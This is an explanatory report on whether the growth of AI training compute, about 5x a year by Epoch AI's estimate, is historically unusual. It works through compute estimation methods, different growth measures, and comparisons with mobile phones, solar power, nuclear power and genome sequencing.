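# Is the growth of AI compute historically unusual? Comparisons with other industries

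## How fast AI training compute is growing

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the largest models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and forecasts of what AI will be able to do by 2030 often assume that it will keep growing at about that rate. To judge whether it can, forecasters have looked for precedents in other fast-growing industries, such as mobile phones, solar power, genome sequencing, memory chips, internet traffic, wartime factories and railways. These comparisons all depend on an estimate of AI's growth rate, which has changed considerably since 2018.

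### Compute, FLOP and training runs

An AI model of the current kind consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training means passing data through the model, measuring how far its predictions miss, and nudging the parameters so that they miss by less. For a language model the prediction is mostly of the next word in a text. The arithmetic is nothing more than additions and multiplications, repeated on an enormous scale. One addition or multiplication on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A training run is the whole process that produces one model, and the number of FLOP in it is the model's training compute. (FLOP is a quantity of work, like kilometres driven. FLOP/s, which looks similar, is a speed and belongs to chips.)

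The totals are written in scientific notation, so 4e25 means a 4 followed by 25 zeros. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, Meta used roughly that much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B, running 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. A single H100 working at the same efficiency would have needed more than 3,000 years.

A frontier model is one of the largest by training compute when it is released. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) includes the top ten, but Epoch uses the top five for its trend in language models. Because the definition is relative, a frontier model from 2020 would be small today.

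### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Writers on AI express the same growth in three ways. The growth factor, g, is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. After t months the quantity has multiplied by g^(t/12), and setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 5x a year that is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the number of them gained in a year is the base-10 logarithm of g. For 5x a year it is 0.7, which amounts to a tenfold rise about every 17 months.

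| Growth factor (per year) | Doubling time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year | Total rise after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 | 0.18 | 8-fold |
| 2x | 12.0 | 0.30 | 32-fold |
| 3.3x | 7.0 | 0.52 | 390-fold |
| 4x | 6.0 | 0.60 | 1,000-fold |
| 5x | 5.2 | 0.70 | 3,100-fold |
| 10x | 3.6 | 1.00 | 100,000-fold |

Small differences in annual growth rates compound into large differences in compute. Recent estimates for AI disagree by about the gap between 4x and 5x a year, and after five years the faster rate yields about three times as much compute.

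### The trend in late 2026

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (version of 5 November 2026). Over that period, the trend among the top five has risen about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's 90% interval, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, is 4x to 6x a year. Over six years, those rates compound to 4,100-fold and 47,000-fold growth, so even past growth is known only to within a factor of about ten.

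In 2024, Epoch AI checked whether the largest training runs were on trend by starting from GPT-3, the largest model of its day at 3e23 FLOP, and extending lines at 4x and 5x a year. The table repeats Epoch's figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra and extends the same lines to two later models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the largest runs of 2026. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts its training at nearly 1e27 calculations, more than 50 million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018.

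| Model | Release | Estimated training FLOP | Line at 4x a year | Line at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3e23 | 3e23 | 3e23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2e25 | 1e25 | 3e25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5e25 | 4e25 | 8e25 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 5e26 | 2e26 | 6e26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 (lines drawn to October) | just under 1e27 | 2e27 | 9e27 |

Until early 2025, the record-setting models fell between the two growth lines, but GPT-6 Astra falls below both. Its estimated compute is only about twice that of xAI's Grok-3, which came out more than a year and a half earlier. Growth of 5x a year would have produced about a fourteenfold increase over that period. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, compute grew by an average of roughly 3.6x a year. An earlier release date for GPT-6 Astra would narrow the gap a little, but the 5x line is already at about 2.5e27 FLOP in January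 2026.

Independent evidence suggests that a run of 9e27 FLOP was not easily achievable. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, the largest data center as of December 2025, could do the work of about 70 GPT-4 training runs, or roughly 1.5e27 FLOP, in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double this by the end of 2026, but a single site would still fall well short of 9e27 FLOP unless the run lasted much longer.

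The shortfall also has a plausible explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. (Pretraining is the first phase of training, on a huge body of general data.) Chips were scarce, and a newer method, further training in step-by-step reasoning, gave similar gains with less compute. At the time, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, expected no pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027. GPT-6 Astra came close to that size in 2026, but its figure includes all its training, not just pretraining.

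The 5x figure may still be right. A line through the top five models starts lower than a line from GPT-3, which was the largest model of its time, so GPT-6 Astra would sit closer to Epoch's fitted trend than to the lines in the table. Bhatia's number is also an outside estimate, because the big AI companies do not publish the details, and if it is ten times too low, the model would be back on the 5x line. But extending growth of 5x a year from GPT-3 to the present gives a model much larger than the one OpenAI appears to have trained.

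### Estimating the compute of a single model

Few developers report training compute, so researchers reconstruct it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its method, describes three ways of doing so.

Epoch prefers to estimate training compute by counting operations. For the usual kind of language model, training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training examples (for text, word fragments called tokens) × the number of passes through the data. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter on the forward pass through the network, a multiplication and an addition, plus four on the backward pass, when the computer calculates how to adjust the parameters.

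If the size of a model or its training data is secret, training compute may still be estimated from details of the hardware. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, typically 30% to 50% in large runs. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 16,000 chips × 72 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4, or 4.0e25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate from parameters and data is 3.8e25 FLOP. The two methods often agree this closely when both sets of facts are public. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, OpenAI obtained 5.0e17 FLOP from the hardware and 4.7e17 from counting operations.

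The last resort is to estimate a model's compute from its test scores, using a curve of score against compute fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Its guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the facts about the model's hardware and training time are second-hand. Taken literally, the label gives GPT-4 a 90% range of 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. In Epoch's 2025 list of 33 models above 1e25 FLOP, only nine estimates are labeled "high-precision", and none of those nine models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

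Errors in the estimates for single models distort the growth rate less than errors that drift over time. If every estimate is too low by the same factor, the growth rate does not change, and random errors partly cancel. But if the figures for 2020 are right and those for 2026 are three times too low, because companies have grown more secretive and outsiders guess cautiously, the true annual growth factor is higher by a factor of 1.2 (the sixth root of 3), and 5x a year becomes 6x. If the 2026 figures are instead three times too high, 5x becomes 4.2x. A threefold drift in either direction would not be extreme, and it is about enough to span Epoch's whole interval.

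### From 3.4 months to 5.2

The first widely cited estimate was far higher than today's. In a 2018 post, OpenAI plotted the training compute for a selection of well-known AI results, from AlexNet to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and found a 300,000-fold increase, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. That is 11.5x a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10x. It estimated that before 2012 compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in step with Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the new trend would stop in the short term, and added that past trends could not show how long it would last.

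It did not last at that rate. By May 2024 Epoch AI, with a much larger set of models, had arrived at a recommended summary of 4x to 5x a year. Behind this lay several results that do not quite coincide:

- 4.1x a year from 2010 to 2024 for all "notable" models, those that were highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used
- 5.3x over the same years for frontier models, slowing to 4.2x after 2018 (90% interval 3.6x to 4.9x)
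- 5.0x for the largest language models after mid-2020 (3.1x to 7.3x)

Part of the fall from OpenAI's figure reflects a real slowdown, for which Epoch found strong evidence. Epoch suggested, without much confidence, that researchers could scale up quickly before 2018 because their experiments had been far smaller than the available hardware allowed. Past about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters of chips, which take money and time.

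The choice of data accounts for another part of the difference. OpenAI's series ended on AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch later excluded as an outlier, along with the related AlphaGo Master, because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including the two programs lowers Epoch's estimate of frontier growth since 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year, because they raise the starting point of that period.

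### The comparison of August 2024

In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study of whether AI training compute could keep growing at about 4x a year through 2030. Epoch wrote that this rate outpaced "even some of the fastest technological expansions in recent history", and gave what it called the peak growth rates of three: mobile phone adoption (2x a year from 1980 to 1987), solar energy capacity installation (1.5x a year from 2001 to 2010) and human genome sequencing (3.3x a year from 2008 to 2015). At these rates, AI training compute doubles every 6 months, compared with 12 months for phones, 20 for solar power and 7 for sequencing. AI's lead over sequencing is small, and it disappears if one keeps the two AlphaGo programs in the AI trend.

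The rest of the study assessed four technical constraints: electric power, chip manufacturing capacity, training data and the delays inherent in very large computations. It concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by the same factor that GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a model whose text was often muddled. The study mostly left open whether anyone would pay for a run of that size.

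Precedents from other industries are relevant to that open question, and to any obstacles an engineering assessment misses. If no other industry has kept up such a rate for a decade, that is some reason to expect the growth of AI compute to slow before 2030. Epoch has since pointed to possible causes of a slowdown. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. The leading companies may also soon hold so much of the world's AI hardware that their compute cannot grow much faster than total chip production.

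Starting from 1e27 FLOP in October 2026, the largest training run has to grow by about 3.5x a year to reach 2e29 FLOP, the size the study judged feasible, by the end of 2030. At 5x a year, it would pass that mark in early 2030 and reach about 9e29 by the end of the year. At the rates Epoch gave for other technologies, it would still be below 2e29 at the end of 2030, reaching 1.5e29 at the rate for genome sequencing, 2e28 at the rate for mobile phones, and about 5e27 at the rate for solar power.

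## Which measure of AI compute is being compared

In 2024, Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute with that of mobile phones, solar power and genome sequencing, but these growth rates measure different things. Phone adoption figures count every user, regardless of how good the phones are. Training compute rises whenever chips get faster, and its trend is based on only the largest projects. Other measures of AI hardware and spending give recent growth rates as low as 1.2x a year.

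### Counts, performance and spending

A physical count is a number of things, such as chips, phones or aircraft. A performance-weighted quantity also accounts for what each thing can do, so it is measured in FLOP, bits of memory or bytes carried. Spending is the money paid, usually adjusted for inflation. Total performance equals the physical count times the average performance per item, and it also equals spending times performance per dollar. Growth factors multiply in the same way.

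The usual unit of AI hardware performance is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated sales, calculates it from the peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on short, low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform per second. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Google's older TPU v5e counts as only 0.2, although each is one chip in a physical count.

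The choice of measure matters a lot, even within one industry and one year. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates of the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold in the third quarters of 2024 and 2025.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2x |
| Spending on chips | $29 billion | $51 billion | 1.8x |
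| Rated power of chips | 1.1 gigawatts | 2.1 gigawatts | 2.0x |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 1.4 million | 3.9 million | 2.9x |

The number of chips rose by a fifth while their computing power nearly tripled, because the average chip became 2.4 times as powerful. Nvidia's customers were moving from the H100 to the Blackwell generation, whose chips do about 2.5 times as much work and cost around 1.6 times as much. (The totals for spending and power are slightly too low for 2024, since Epoch has no price or power figure for 250,000 older Amazon chips.)

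A change of chip generation makes the gap unusually wide, so 1.2x probably understates long-run growth in the number of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers a longer period but only the leading systems, reports that their performance has grown 2.5x a year since 2019 and the number of chips in them 1.6x. Computing power has also grown faster than the number of chips in more recent data. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the combined computing power of those shipments doubled.

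Performance can also be measured in more than one way. Peak arithmetic speed leaves out memory and communication between chips, which both affect how fast a finished model runs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index, introduced in November 2026, that accounts for both. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. A forecaster could reasonably use either figure for the growth of AI hardware.

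### The largest project, the whole industry and the installed stock

A growth rate can describe the largest single project or the whole industry. It can also describe what the industry adds each year or everything it has installed so far. These choices change the growth rate even when the unit stays the same.

A stock and its additions grow at the same rate only if the additions have grown steadily for years. When growth in additions slows, growth in the stock takes time to fall to the new rate. The world's installed AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so that year's additions were twice the capacity installed at the start of the year. If the industry added the same amount in 2026, the stock would still grow 1.7x. If additions instead grew 2.5x a year, the stock would grow 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027, then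 approach 2.5x a year.

The main current series are as follows.

| Measure | Kind and scope | Growth factor (per year) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs | Performance, largest projects | 5x | Since 2020 |
| Cost of frontier training runs | Spending, largest projects | 3.5x | Not stated |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | Performance, largest project | 3.3x (doubling every 7 months) | Since August 2024 |
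| Power of the largest data centre | Electric power, largest project | 2.3x (doubling every 10 months) | Since mid-2024 |
| Installed computing capacity | Performance, industry stock | 3.3x | 2022 to 2025 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | Performance, industry additions | 2.5x, after about 6x in 2023 | Since 2024 |
| Rated power of chips sold per quarter | Electric power, industry additions | 2.0x | Third quarters, 2024 to 2025 |
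| Number of chips sold per quarter | Physical count, industry additions | 1.2x | Third quarters, 2024 to 2025 |
| Chip price-performance | Performance per dollar | 1.49x | 2023 to 2025 |

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total available capacity was growing 3.3x a year (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x), but it fitted the trend to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which measures additions to capacity. The estimate also averages two very different periods. One year at 6x followed by two at 2.5x works out at about 3.3x a year. The stock tripled in 2025, so 3.3x is probably a little high for the present. It is also well above the 2.3x a year that Epoch AI found in an older series, which starts in 2019 and covers only Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect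 a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch AI fitted its trend for the largest data centre to only ten record-holders. When it varied their sizes and dates at random within plausible errors, the growth rate mostly fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. The record also grows in jumps. In June 2026 Epoch expected no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion would bring the record back to its trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. If Hyperion reaches its planned 3.7 million by January 2028, the record will still have grown about 3x a year since Colossus 1 in September 2024. The largest site may also not be a single training cluster, because its owner may divide the chips among many jobs.

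Electric power grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. The largest data centre drew 237 megawatts in August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest by September 2026, has about 950 megawatts. Power grew 2.3x a year and computing capacity 3.3x, which implies that computation per watt improved 1.4x a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same figure, a 40% annual gain, for chips' energy efficiency. The gap is wider for frontier training runs, where as of 2025 power was roughly doubling each year while compute grew about fourfold. Epoch AI attributes this to efficient hardware, less precise arithmetic and longer runs, since a run that lasts twice as long does twice the work at the same power. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak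 demand of New York State.

### How much of the growth is extra spending

The compute of a training run equals its cost times the compute that each dollar buys. With Epoch AI's current growth factors for cost and price-performance, this gives

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

which is close to the measured 5x a year. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and so allow a division into shares. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25 and that of 1.49 is 0.40, so spending accounts for 1.25 out of 1.65, or about three quarters of the growth. Better value for money accounts for the rest. On a fixed budget, price-performance alone would have made the largest run about 7 times larger after five years, against about 3,100 times at 5x a year.

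The close match is partly luck. The 5x figure covers the years since 2020, the 1.49x figure covers 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI gives no starting date for the 3.5x. Price-performance also improved unevenly. Epoch calculated it by dividing the combined peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips took over. The 90% interval for the 1.49x figure is 1.36x to 1.66x.

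That method may also overstate the improvement ordinary buyers saw. Epoch prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what they pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside customer would pay. If these chips make up a growing share of the total, average performance per dollar rises even if no chip gets better or cheaper. Elsewhere, Epoch estimates that performance per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, if spending still grew 3.5x a year, it would account for 83% of the growth in compute.

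Spending accounts for a smaller share of compute growth under older cost estimates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that costs have grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. If frontier compute grew 4.2x a year after 2018, as Epoch estimates, spending accounts for about 61% of that growth. The exact share is uncertain, but on all of these figures spending contributed more than better chips did.

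Epoch AI's cost figures cover only the energy for the final training run and the part of the hardware's price that corresponds to the time the run used it. They exclude staff and experiments, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows that developers spend most of their research computing budget on work other than final training runs. The cost of the largest runs is growing much faster than the industry's investment. The giant cloud companies that lead data centre construction have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year.

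### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has also split the growth of training compute by its physical causes. It took the ten largest models of their time from 2018 on, fitted a separate exponential trend to each cause, and repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied.

| Cause | Growth factor (per year) | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
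| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Longer training runs | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |

On a logarithmic scale, more chips accounted for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Multiplying the growth rates of the three factors gives 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x Epoch measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor. Among models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3x a year. Chips may also have spent more of their time near peak speed, but Epoch had data on this for only 22 models and left it out of the breakdown.

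This split is compatible with the one between spending and price-performance. A longer run costs more because it occupies the hardware for more time, so more chips and longer runs both count as spending in that calculation. Together they raised chip-hours in the largest runs by 2.6x a year.

The number of chips in the largest training runs is the closest measure in frontier training to a count of phones. It grew 1.69x a year, slower than the 2x Epoch gave for mobile phones in the 1980s and a little faster than the 1.5x for solar power. AI's growth looks unexceptional on this measure, but the fair comparison for an industry-wide count of phones is an industry-wide count of chips.

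Training runs cannot go on getting longer at this rate. A run of 100 days that lengthens 1.53x a year lasts a full year after about three years, and more than two years after five. Runs much longer than one year are unlikely because a developer usually does better to wait for a better cluster. Suppose that the run must end on a fixed date and uses throughout the chips available when it starts. If clusters improve by a factor g each year, a run of L years yields compute in proportion to

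L × g^(−L)

which is largest when L = 1/ln g. More chips and faster chips together improved clusters by 1.69 × 1.41 = 2.4x a year, so the best length is about 14 months. Better training methods that appear in the meantime would favour a still shorter run, while a developer that can add chips partway through has less reason to wait. Once runs stop lengthening, and if nothing else speeds up to compensate, growth of 5x a year falls to 5 / 1.53, or about 3.3x.

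### Why the largest run cannot outgrow the industry for ever

The largest training run uses only part of the world's AI hardware, so it cannot grow faster than installed capacity indefinitely. If the largest run grows 5x a year and installed capacity grows 3.3x, the ratio of the run to capacity rises by about 50% each year.

Some of that rise comes from longer runs. Capacity is a rate, so a run that lasts longer raises the ratio even if it uses no more chips. Longer runs contributed 1.53x a year, about as much as the whole rise. These figures cover different periods, but they suggest that the largest run's share of the world's hardware has not changed much and that the ratio rose mainly because runs got longer.

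That share still appears to be small. A run of 1e27 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra, would need about 290,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that around 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the run would have used about 2% of them. In principle, a single run's share of the industry's compute could grow about fiftyfold.

The developer's own capacity is a much closer limit. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the same run would have used about a sixth of its hardware. The company needs the rest for experiments and serving customers. To keep multiplying the compute in its largest run, it has to keep multiplying its total capacity, most of which it rents from cloud companies that have other customers.

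Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute. The percentage range mainly reflects uncertainty about how long chips take to go into service after they are sold. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents running if the delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data, and its figure for Anthropic is especially rough.

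So the leading companies still have room to grow faster than the industry, but it may last only a few years. If a group of companies holds a share s of the total and grows by a factor a each year while the total grows by a factor b, it reaches the whole total after

ln(1/s) / ln(a/b)

years. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock grew 3x in 2025. Starting from 20% to 30%, three companies growing at OpenAI's rate would reach 100% in about four to six years. Epoch's own illustration uses OpenAI and Anthropic alone, with a joint share of 20%, and has them at about 80% within five years. Their growth would have to slow before then, since Google, Meta and many smaller users will not give up all their chips.

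After that, the leading companies could sustain growth of 4x a year only if the whole industry grew at that rate. With price-performance improving 1.49x a year, spending on new chips would eventually have to grow about 2.7x a year, well above the recent 1.7x growth in the cloud companies' capital expenditure. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth. Progress would continue even if spending grew more slowly, because chips would keep improving and even constant spending would enlarge the stock for years. The largest run could also keep growing faster than the industry for a while if its developer moved hardware to it from other work.

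How long runs can keep growing faster than the industry total therefore depends on how fast that total grows. Demand from the leading companies could speed up chip production, but the data since 2024 do not show this so far. If installed capacity settles at the 2.5x annual growth of recent chip sales, a run whose compute grows 5x a year would double relative to the industry every year. Longer runs could account for only part of that doubling. The run's share of the world's chips would still have to rise about 1.3x a year, and would have to double every year once runs stop lengthening.

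## Mobile phones, solar power and genome sequencing

Public data reproduce the three growth rates in Epoch AI's 2024 comparison: about 2x a year for mobile phones, 1.5x for solar power and 3.3x for genome sequencing. But the phone figure starts from the number of customers in one small country, and solar power grew faster outside the years Epoch called its peak. The sequencing figure is based on a rough doubling time, and public archives grew more slowly than that even in 2015.

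### Mobile phones

The standard figures for mobile phones come from the International Telecommunication Union, and the World Bank republishes them. According to Our World in Data's *Mobile phone subscriptions*, they count subscriptions with a voice service, including prepaid accounts used in the past three months, so a person with two subscriptions counts twice. FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in World*, a copy kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists 0.00053 subscriptions per 100 people in 1980 and 0.051 in 1987. Subscriptions per person therefore grew 96-fold in seven years, or 1.92x a year. With population growth included, total subscriptions grew about 1.95x a year, so Epoch's 2x is a fair rounding.

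The starting level is very low, at 0.00053 subscriptions per 100 people in 1980, or about 23,500 subscriptions in a world population of about 4.4 billion. Statistics Finland's *Number of mobile phone subscriptions and number of subscriptions per 100 population* (2009) gives 23,482 for Finland alone that year, so the world figure appears to count only Finland. The series has Finland at zero in 1979, which suggests that the records, rather than mobile phone use in Finland, began in 1980.

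Mobile subscriptions in Finland grew slowly, at 1.23x a year from 1980 to 1987, based on FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Finland*. Japan had none in 1980, according to FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Japan*, and its subscriptions grew 1.5x a year from 1981 to 1987. The world total grew faster than either because country after country opened its first network. Without Finland, the world series would start at zero and its growth factor would be undefined.

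The US series is cleaner because it covers one market from soon after its launch. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) lists 0.20 million American subscribers in June 1985, 0.50 million in 1986, 0.89 million in 1987 and 97 million in 2000. The number of subscribers grew 2.5x in the first year and 1.8x in the second. Growth averaged 1.85x a year over the first five years and 1.5x a year over all fifteen. Revenue grew more slowly, at 1.4x a year over the fifteen years (without adjusting for inflation), because annual revenue per subscriber fell from about $1,760 to about $510.

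After 1987, world subscriptions per head kept growing by 1.5x a year for twelve years, reaching 8 per 100 people in 1999. The rate then fell to about 1.27x a year up to 2005, and from 2010 to 2024 it was under 1.03x, because by then there was almost one subscription for every person. Epoch's window ended when the world had one subscription for every 2,000 people, less than a two-thousandth of the 2024 level of 112 per 100. Epoch's growth rate therefore comes from the very beginning of an S-curve, in which growth starts out nearly exponential and then levels off at a ceiling.

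### The effect of a tiny starting level

A growth factor over T years is

g = (final level / starting level)^(1/T)

so if the starting level had been k times higher and the final level the same, g would be lower by a factor of k^(1/T). Suppose that the world had begun 1980 with 235,000 subscriptions, ten times the recorded number, and still had 2.6 million in 1987. Tenfold over seven years is a factor of 1.39 a year, so measured growth would drop from 1.92x to 1.38x. An extra 211,000 phones in 1980, trivial beside the billions to come, would have taken phones from well above solar power in Epoch's list to below it.

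An industry that starts small can grow by a large factor in its first years even if it adds the same amount every year. If it begins with 1 unit and adds 100 a year, it grows 101x in the first year, about 2x in the second and about 1.5x in the third. The starting level matters less over longer periods. Over twenty years, a tenfold change in the starting level changes the average annual growth factor by a factor of only 1.12.

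AI is less exposed to this problem now than it was in the early 2010s, when the largest training runs were small experiments. Spending on AI chips grew 1.8x between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, when it reached $51 billion. The American mobile phone industry also grew 1.8x from 1987 to 1988, but its revenue that year was only $1.8 billion. By 2000, when its annual revenue had reached $49 billion, growth had slowed to 1.27x. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and chip purchases differ from customers' phone bills, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap between the sizes of the two industries when each was growing 1.8x a year.

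### Solar power

Solar capacity is performance-weighted because it measures the watts that panels can produce in full sun, so a more efficient panel counts for more. Epoch's phrase "solar energy capacity installation" could mean either the total installed or the amount added each year. The data behind Earth Policy Institute's *The Great Transition*, a 2015 book on the shift away from fossil fuels, show installed capacity rising from 1.6 gigawatts (GW) in 2001 to 41 GW in 2010, or 1.44x a year. Yearly additions rose from 0.32 GW to 17 GW over the same period, or 1.56x a year, so Epoch's 1.5x lies between the two rates.

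Solar additions grew faster between 2006 and 2011, at 1.8x a year, and in 2008 alone they grew 2.5x. Spain accounted for 43% of the capacity added worldwide in 2008, as developers hurried to finish before a subsidy was cut. Its additions fell from 2.9 GW that year to 0.06 GW in 2009. Solar growth in some countries came close to the growth rates seen in AI. Italy's installed capacity grew 3.2x a year from 2007 to 2011, and China's grew 2.6x a year from 2008 to 2013. Italy's growth slowed to 1.17x a year in the two years after 2011.

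Starting from a small base explains less of the growth in solar power than it does for mobile phones. Installed solar capacity grew between 1.3x and 1.6x a year in the late 1990s, when the world had less than 1 GW, but it grew fastest around 2008 to 2011, when tens of gigawatts were already in place.

The later record is unusually long and strong. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), from a solar research programme linked to the International Energy Agency, estimates that the world added 698 GW in 2025 and had 2,973 GW installed at the end of the year. Additions grew 1.28x a year over the fifteen years from 2010. In 2023 they grew 1.9x, from a base of 242 GW, which no one could call tiny. Growth then slowed to 1.28x in 2024 and 1.16x in 2025. (About 90 GW of the 2025 figure is the experts' own estimate of installations missing from official statistics.)

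The solar industry could supply about 1,000 GW a year if it had the buyers. IEA PVPS describes a glut in which Chinese panel prices fell by more than 60% from early 2023 and manufacturers lost money, while permits, grid connections and congested power lines, rather than factory capacity, limited growth in more and more markets. The trade group SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW of installations for 2025. Its central forecast is for a drop to 612 GW in 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*. GreenTech Lead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* calls this the first fall in over two decades, although the IEA PVPS figures also show a slight dip in 2012. The expected drop is mainly due to China, where developers rushed to complete projects before a 2025 deadline.

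Nuclear power is the obvious rival to solar for the fastest growth in energy. The world had roughly 1 GW of nuclear capacity in 1960, 17 GW in 1970 and 250 GW in 1985. Capacity grew about 1.25x a year over the whole period and about 1.3x a year in the 1960s, when the low starting level inflated the rate. Solar grew faster from a similar size. Its capacity was 16 GW in 2008 and grew about 1.36x a year for the next fifteen years, compared with 1.2x a year for nuclear from 1970 to 1985. A gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity a year than a gigawatt of reactors, but that affects the levels much more than the growth rates. Nuclear growth later nearly stopped, and capacity has risen by only about a fifth since 1990. Solar was therefore a reasonable choice for the energy comparison, at least over nuclear.

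### Genome sequencing

Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical letters, or bases, in DNA. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Big Data* that the amount of sequence data produced had doubled about every seven months over the previous decade, which matches Epoch's 3.3x a year.

Genome sequencing is the precedent closest to AI, but it has the weakest data. Stephens and colleagues plotted the number of human genomes sequenced and the world's yearly sequencing capacity, using selected milestones from the published literature, not a yearly survey. Later writers have applied the seven-month doubling time to different quantities. *Essential nucleic acid omics* (2026), a guide for newcomers to the field, applies it to the number of human genomes sequenced from 2001 to 2015. That would be 24 doublings, enough to turn one genome into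 17 million, but the 2015 estimate was about 250,000, including those still in progress.

The same 250,000 genomes can support very different growth rates:

- Starting from one genome in 2001, growth was 2.4x a year.
- Starting from 60 in 2008, it was 3.3x.
- Starting from five in 2008, it was 4.7x, about the pace of AI training compute.

Scientists had published only a handful of individual human genomes by 2008, so the highest figure is not absurd. As with phones, the problem is the small starting number, which is even smaller here. Many of the 250,000 were exomes (the 1% to 2% of DNA that codes for proteins), not whole genomes.

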